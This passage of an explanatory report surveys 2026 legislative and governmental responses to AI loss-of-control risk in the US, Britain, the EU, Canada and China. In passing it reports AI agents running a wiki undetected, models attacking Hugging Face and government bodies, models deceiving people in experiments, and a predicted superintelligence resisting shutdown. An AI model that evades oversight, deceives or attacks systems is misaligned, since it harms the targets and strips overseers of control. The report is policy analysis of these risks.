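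The SAFE AI draft deals more directly than any other leading proposal with AI that helps build better AI. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. But the government would need skilled evaluators, and in the 2021–22 survey Republican state legislators were much less willing than Democrats to build that expertise. Most of the measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

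The kill-switch bill would require much less. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. This is a sensible minimum, and even a legislator who trusts the companies might want it. But somebody has to notice the problem before using the switch, and OpenAI's agents ran a German wiki for two months before outsiders discovered them. Shutting down a company's own computers would also not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere.

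According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, their bill would prohibit superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has set rules, and punish violations of the ban with up to 20 years in prison. Some news reports, including the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), say that they introduced the bill on 3 September. But Axios noted that day that the full text was not yet out, and Roll Call described the proposal as unnumbered when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, so they had only announced it on 3 September. The Sanders bill from March in the Senate's records is the separate moratorium on data centers.

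The ban defines superintelligence surprisingly broadly, covering systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a wide range of tasks and systems that people could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the Associated Press's account (Cappelletti, 2026), makes the ban sound narrower because it mentions systems that exceed human ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, but not those that only match people. The bill would also prohibit systems with "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people. Some existing models have done this in experiments, so a strict regulator might conclude that the ban already applied to them.

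Several employees of AI companies endorsed the ban. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The bill makes most sense to a legislator who thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence go right and doesn't expect a regulator to find out in time. Steinhauser, who also wants Congress to act, credited Sanders and Casar with taking the problem seriously but asked for a "more measured approach". A legislator can fear superintelligence as much as Sanders does and still think the definition is unworkable.

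The Senate draft by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune once seemed to have better prospects than any of these. In September, sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that it was the only proposal with a chance before 2027 and might appear within a week. Hashim and colleagues did not include it among the three serious frontier AI bills they counted on 4 December.

All unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills need 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The three newest proposals have one Republican sponsor among them, on the SAFE AI draft.

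## How Britain, the European Union and China have responded

In November 2023 Britain, the European Union, the United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, the joint statement from the first international summit on AI safety. The declaration, quoted by the House of Lords Library, warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". All four had acknowledged this danger while Schumer was still holding his forums in Washington.

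Britain has not passed the AI law that Labour promised in its manifesto, though the party has had a large majority in the House of Commons since July 2024. A British government with a majority faces nothing comparable to the committee chairs, filibuster and presidential veto that a bill has to get past in Congress. This suggests that those obstacles are not the main reason the United States lacks such a law.

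### The law that British ministers promised

British ministers have not denied the danger. In a 2025 speech Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. But their plans for a law kept changing. In January 2025, according to the House of Lords Library, the government said it would consult on legislation and give the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, a basis in law. In March a minister said the consultation would come "in due course". In June The Guardian reported that ministers had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. By December Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, wanted a few specific measures instead of a comprehensive bill. The government had not published a draft of any of these plans.

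### The Lords debates of January 2026

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence three times in January 2026. Its members aren't elected, so they can bring up an unfamiliar danger with little political risk.

On 8 January Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Hansard, republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026). He told peers that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10% to 25%. Amodei gave that range in a 2023 interview, but he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, which includes disasters that most people would survive.

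Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with the speech, and three other peers who spoke that month also acknowledged its support. One of them, Baroness Ritchie of Labour, cited its briefings as the source of her understanding that "no technical solution is in sight". Several peers who quote the same scientists and ask for the same three things may therefore have read the same briefing rather than reached their views separately.

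Peers also raised concerns beyond the campaign's message. Baroness Kidron, an independent, was more worried about the British state's dependence on American suppliers. She mentioned a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had awarded to Palantir that week, and said AI would escape control because "we have designed systems in which no one is responsible".

Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted a commission like Mary Warnock's, which worked out rules for research on human embryos between 1982 and 1984. Warnock's committee set a limit of 14 days when scientists could keep embryos alive for only about two days. The rule has lasted 40 years, so it is a good example of a country setting a limit before the technology reaches it. However, a 14-day limit is easy to measure, while AI companies can't agree on how to measure a model's capability. A foreign laboratory that broke the embryo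 rule also posed no danger to people in Britain.

Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use", so the medicines regulator deals with medical AI, the financial regulator with AI in banks, and so on. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted to ask whether this gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" He thought a single bill covering everything would probably miss something.

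That is a sensible objection to a single AI bill, but Labour's manifesto had instead promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, which already answers Leong's question about the level. Regulation at the point of use can also miss dangers that arise before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, when no hospital or bank was using them, so regulators of hospitals and banks would have had no reason to examine them.

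On 26 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked how the government planned to regulate superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that superintelligence was "the subject of ongoing debate regarding its definition and whether it is achievable", according to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament. She said that existing regulators would draw on the AI Security Institute's findings. Lord Browne, another Labour peer, asked her to assure the House that the existing structures were adequate. She agreed that regulators "need to be equipped" and described how the government was helping them, but did not give that assurance.

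Lloyd was right that the definition is disputed. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives on 8 January, had asked for an internationally accepted definition of AGI because people use the term to mean so many things. But a statute can define its own terms, so the dispute is a weak reason to wait. Doubt about whether superintelligence is achievable is also a weak reason, since Leong had accepted that some experts expect AGI by 2030, and a law can take years to pass and take effect.

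### Whether a moratorium could work

Hunt raised the subject again on 29 January, asking about an international moratorium. In Parallel Parliament's text, ten peers spoke before the minister. About five wanted a moratorium or ban and about five thought it undesirable or unworkable, but the count is approximate because some speeches supported both positions. Lord Patel, for example, said he agreed with Hunt about moratoriums and later said that "moratoriums will not work".

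Most of the doubts were about whether a moratorium was feasible rather than about the danger. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, called one "highly desirable" but thought it impossible in the short term, because Trump would neither regulate AI nor help others to do so. Lord Tarassenko, an independent who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested consulting on a law that would compel companies to open their models to the institute, whose tests rely on voluntary agreements.

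Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that nuclear weapons had spread even though they need large, visible facilities, and that superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West building it. But three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith, also a Conservative, had said that the most advanced systems depend on massive data centres and on chips made with scarce, specialised machines.

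Goldsmith's description is more accurate for building a frontier model with today's methods. Al-Qaeda could not secretly build a data centre that draws as much power as a city. Markham's argument applies better to theft, because a group that stole a finished model could run it on far less hardware than its developer needed to train it. The risk of theft is a reason for strict security at the companies, with or without a moratorium.

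Lloyd neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She described the government's £500 million fund for British AI companies and its plans for data centres, and said that British leadership in developing and using AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". Ministers often present growth and safety as compatible, but Lloyd treated growth as a means to safety. A larger British industry may help defend against foreign hackers, but it is harder to see how it would help if nobody knows how to control the systems it builds.

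None of these discussions could end in a vote. Neither could MPs' December 2025 debate on AI safety, because they held it in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members can't call votes (Parallel Parliament, 2025). An MP could therefore call for a ban without having to vote for one, and a minister could reject it without risking defeat.

### The shutdown amendment and the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

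In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because the definition requires all three, it excludes a system that escaped oversight and attacked the power grid but did not upset international stability.

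In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Sobel urged the Lords to take up the amendment that autumn. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, he admitted that a kill switch has limits. He also wanted a ban because he expected a superintelligent system to resist being switched off.

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Sobel had announced his plan in July, so the bill was not a response to Coxon. ControlAI drafted it, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report from the legal news service Out-Law. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison sentences, restrict the precursors to superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told the Commons that "no company,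 government or individual knows how" to keep superintelligent AI under control.

The bill defines superintelligence as systems that could seriously harm national security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. The American ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would cover any system that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Sobel's definition is narrower and easier to defend, since it wouldn't prohibit a system merely for being as clever as a person. But it is harder to apply in advance, because a developer might not learn that a model could defeat the authorities until after building it. The restrictions on precursors are presumably meant to deal with this problem.

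The bill had little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. The bill's second reading was set for 13 November, a Friday, when the Commons considers such bills. If MPs run out of time to debate one, a single member can block it by shouting "object". A private member's bill also usually needs the government's support, which ministers ruled out on the day Sobel introduced his. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers said the bill was not the "right approach" but that they were exploring narrower action on national security risks.

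Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Serving ministers have to defend the government's agreed position in public or resign, so former ministers are freer to sign such a letter. Their signatures don't show whether they changed their minds after leaving office or already held this view privately as ministers.

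The letter attracted somewhat fewer names than ControlAI's milder statement, which had 93 supporters at Westminster in May. Support for that statement may have stalled since then. The statement already had 125 supporters in total in early May. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, a Fortune column published on 30 July, Ahmed (2026) says that London politicians "increasingly" think AI should be recognized this way, but gives the number of supporters as more than 125.

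Some supporters also want Britain to build more AI. Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean recognising superintelligence as a security threat and making a "serious and significant investment" in British AI. The two aims are compatible, because Britain could build medical AI without building superintelligence. But asking for both makes it easier for a minister to offer her the investment and postpone recognising the threat.

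### Narayan and Burnham

The British government's language grew stronger during 2026. In a written answer on 3 December 2025, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". In another answer, in March 2026, he said that "many experts" took loss of control seriously. On 12 October, by then attending cabinet, he said that the public was right to expect the government to take recent warnings "extremely seriously", and that it did.

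The government's commitment to legislate hardly changed. In February a minister told the Lords that it would "legislate where necessary" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and Narayan (2026) later promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". Between those statements, in a June debate, Lord Holmes asked for a broad AI bill "now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" (Lords proceedings).

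At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He didn't want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

Lawyers quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) dispute the copyright argument. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. One that copies other people's work without permission will usually face a civil lawsuit, not a criminal charge. The law also doesn't stop a company from training a model abroad. Getty Images had to drop part of its case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place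 in Britain.

The argument about infrastructure is no stronger, because the government is trying to fix the electricity shortage. Leong had told peers in January that new "AI growth zones" would provide gigawatts of capacity by 2030. If the shortage prevents superintelligence in Britain, the government's policy will gradually remove that protection.

On 30 November, Burnham went further than any of his ministers when he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He said this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. At his request, the AI Security Institute published a letter it had written to brief him. The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations"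 and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Legislators had heard this from campaigners and developers. The institute doesn't sell AI or ask donors for money, so a sceptical MP has less reason to dismiss its opinion as hype. It also has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. A well-funded team of testers with direct access to the prime minister may partly explain why Burnham sounds more worried than Trump, though the two leaders also differ in their politics and relations with the industry.

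Burnham proposed four international guardrails in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026): people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at a summit in November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

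The announcement did not revive the manifesto promise. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent but did not propose requiring it. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services and would require organisations to report serious ones within 24 hours. If self-improving AI has come much closer within months, as he warned, a year is a long time to wait for an agreement that may not be binding.

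### The European Union and Canada

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, used her State of the Union speech to quote the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In May 2025 she said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, though officials had once assumed this would happen around 2050. She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, not for stricter controls on AI.

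EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026, two months after Coxon's warning. Von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) costing about €30 billion. She said it needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). At the end of the month, the EU's envoy for industrial AI warned that Europe would fall further behind unless it acted immediately. EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026) describes a plan to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030.

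In public, these officials therefore now mostly emphasise competitiveness instead of risk, although leaders may have discussed risk in Dublin without reporters hearing it. EU law still addresses risk. Under the AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the developer can show otherwise. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025, which companies can follow to show compliance, lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

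In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that selects job applicants. It wanted to postpone those rules by up to 16 months, but it kept the main duties on the developers of the largest models in place. One possible reason is that the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European businesses, while most developers of the largest models are American. Officials who care mostly about European competitiveness would therefore have little reason to relax the duties on those developers.

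A prime minister's speech about losing control of AI is a poor guide to what the law requires. Britain's prime minister now talks about the danger more than the EU's leaders do, but Britain, unlike the EU, has no binding rules on frontier developers.

Canada's Parliament has also held hearings on superintelligence. Canada has its own reasons for concern. According to Breese, it is one of three countries where AI agents reportedly attacked government bodies in 2026. Hearings put warnings on the public record but, like the debates in the Lords, don't oblige a government to act.

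### Chinese party texts

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk used in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from that month.

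On 3 November China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Such standards could cover training and internal testing, which British regulation at the point of use does not. But "safety" can also refer to political content or social stability, so it isn't clear from the phrase alone how much the standards will address loss of control.

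An essay in *Qiushi* shows what the party is willing to have said in its name, but not what Xi Jinping or any other official privately believes. Researchers can compare hundreds of members of Congress who contradict one another in public. Chinese officials may disagree just as much, but a party journal won't print their disagreements. The essay also came out in the month that Xi met Trump, so the party may have published it partly to prepare for those talks or to present China as the responsible power. American and British politicians also tailor their speeches to an audience, but their rivals are free to say so publicly.

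The essay still weakens one argument against regulation. Some American politicians say that China will race ahead because it doesn't care about the danger, but they can no longer cite Chinese officials' silence as evidence. A binding duty on China's developers, or a case in which regulators made one of them delay a powerful model, would be better evidence of China's intentions.

### What the United States and China have told each other

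Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). If Bessent is right, the agreement is much broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text, it is unclear whether an officer would have to choose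 each target or could approve a list of a thousand in a minute.

"Human control" is easy to agree on because it doesn't specify which humans. Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, while a Chinese official could use the same words to mean control by the party. Both could sincerely oppose uncontrolled AI and still disagree about almost every rule for preventing it. That may not matter for a narrow agreement on incidents, because neither government wants a program that nobody controls. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). If the two sides use the channel after an accident, that will be better evidence of shared concern than the wording of either account.

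Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to Chinese developers asking about their safeguards. A member of Congress has little power to make a company in China reply, and the company could answer with the same kind of assurance that American developers give. But Khanna was trying to find out about Chinese safety practices, while many participants in the American debate assume the worst about them. A detailed reply would give supporters of an international agreement claims to check, while a refusal would help those who think cooperation is hopeless.

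### How much institutions explain

Institutions help explain whose concern leads to action. Burnham's opinion matters much more than the opinions of 70 parliamentarians, because his government controls most of the Commons timetable. An American president can block a bill but can't pass one alone. In China, the party leadership can act on a worry without winning over an opposition.

They explain much less about what leaders want. Britain's constitution did not change between January 2026, when Lloyd questioned whether superintelligence was achievable, and November, when Burnham warned of a tipping point. Von der Leyen held the same office when she quoted the extinction statement and when she announced the gigafactories.

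Britain may be cautious partly because it depends on American companies. Leong told the Lords that the government had signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, partly to keep Britain's access to their models. A minister who needs those models might hesitate to be the first to restrict the companies that make them. The EU depends on the same companies and regulated them anyway, but it has a much larger market, which they would be reluctant to leave.

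The EU also had a head start. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so European legislators could add rules on general-purpose models to a bill already under way. British ministers would have had to write a new one. That may explain the delay in 2023 and 2024, but it explains less of the delay in 2026, when a suitable bill was already before Parliament. Sobel had drafted a shutdown power for that bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 30 November the government instead announced an amendment that would commit it to reviewing whether the bill's new rules should cover government services.
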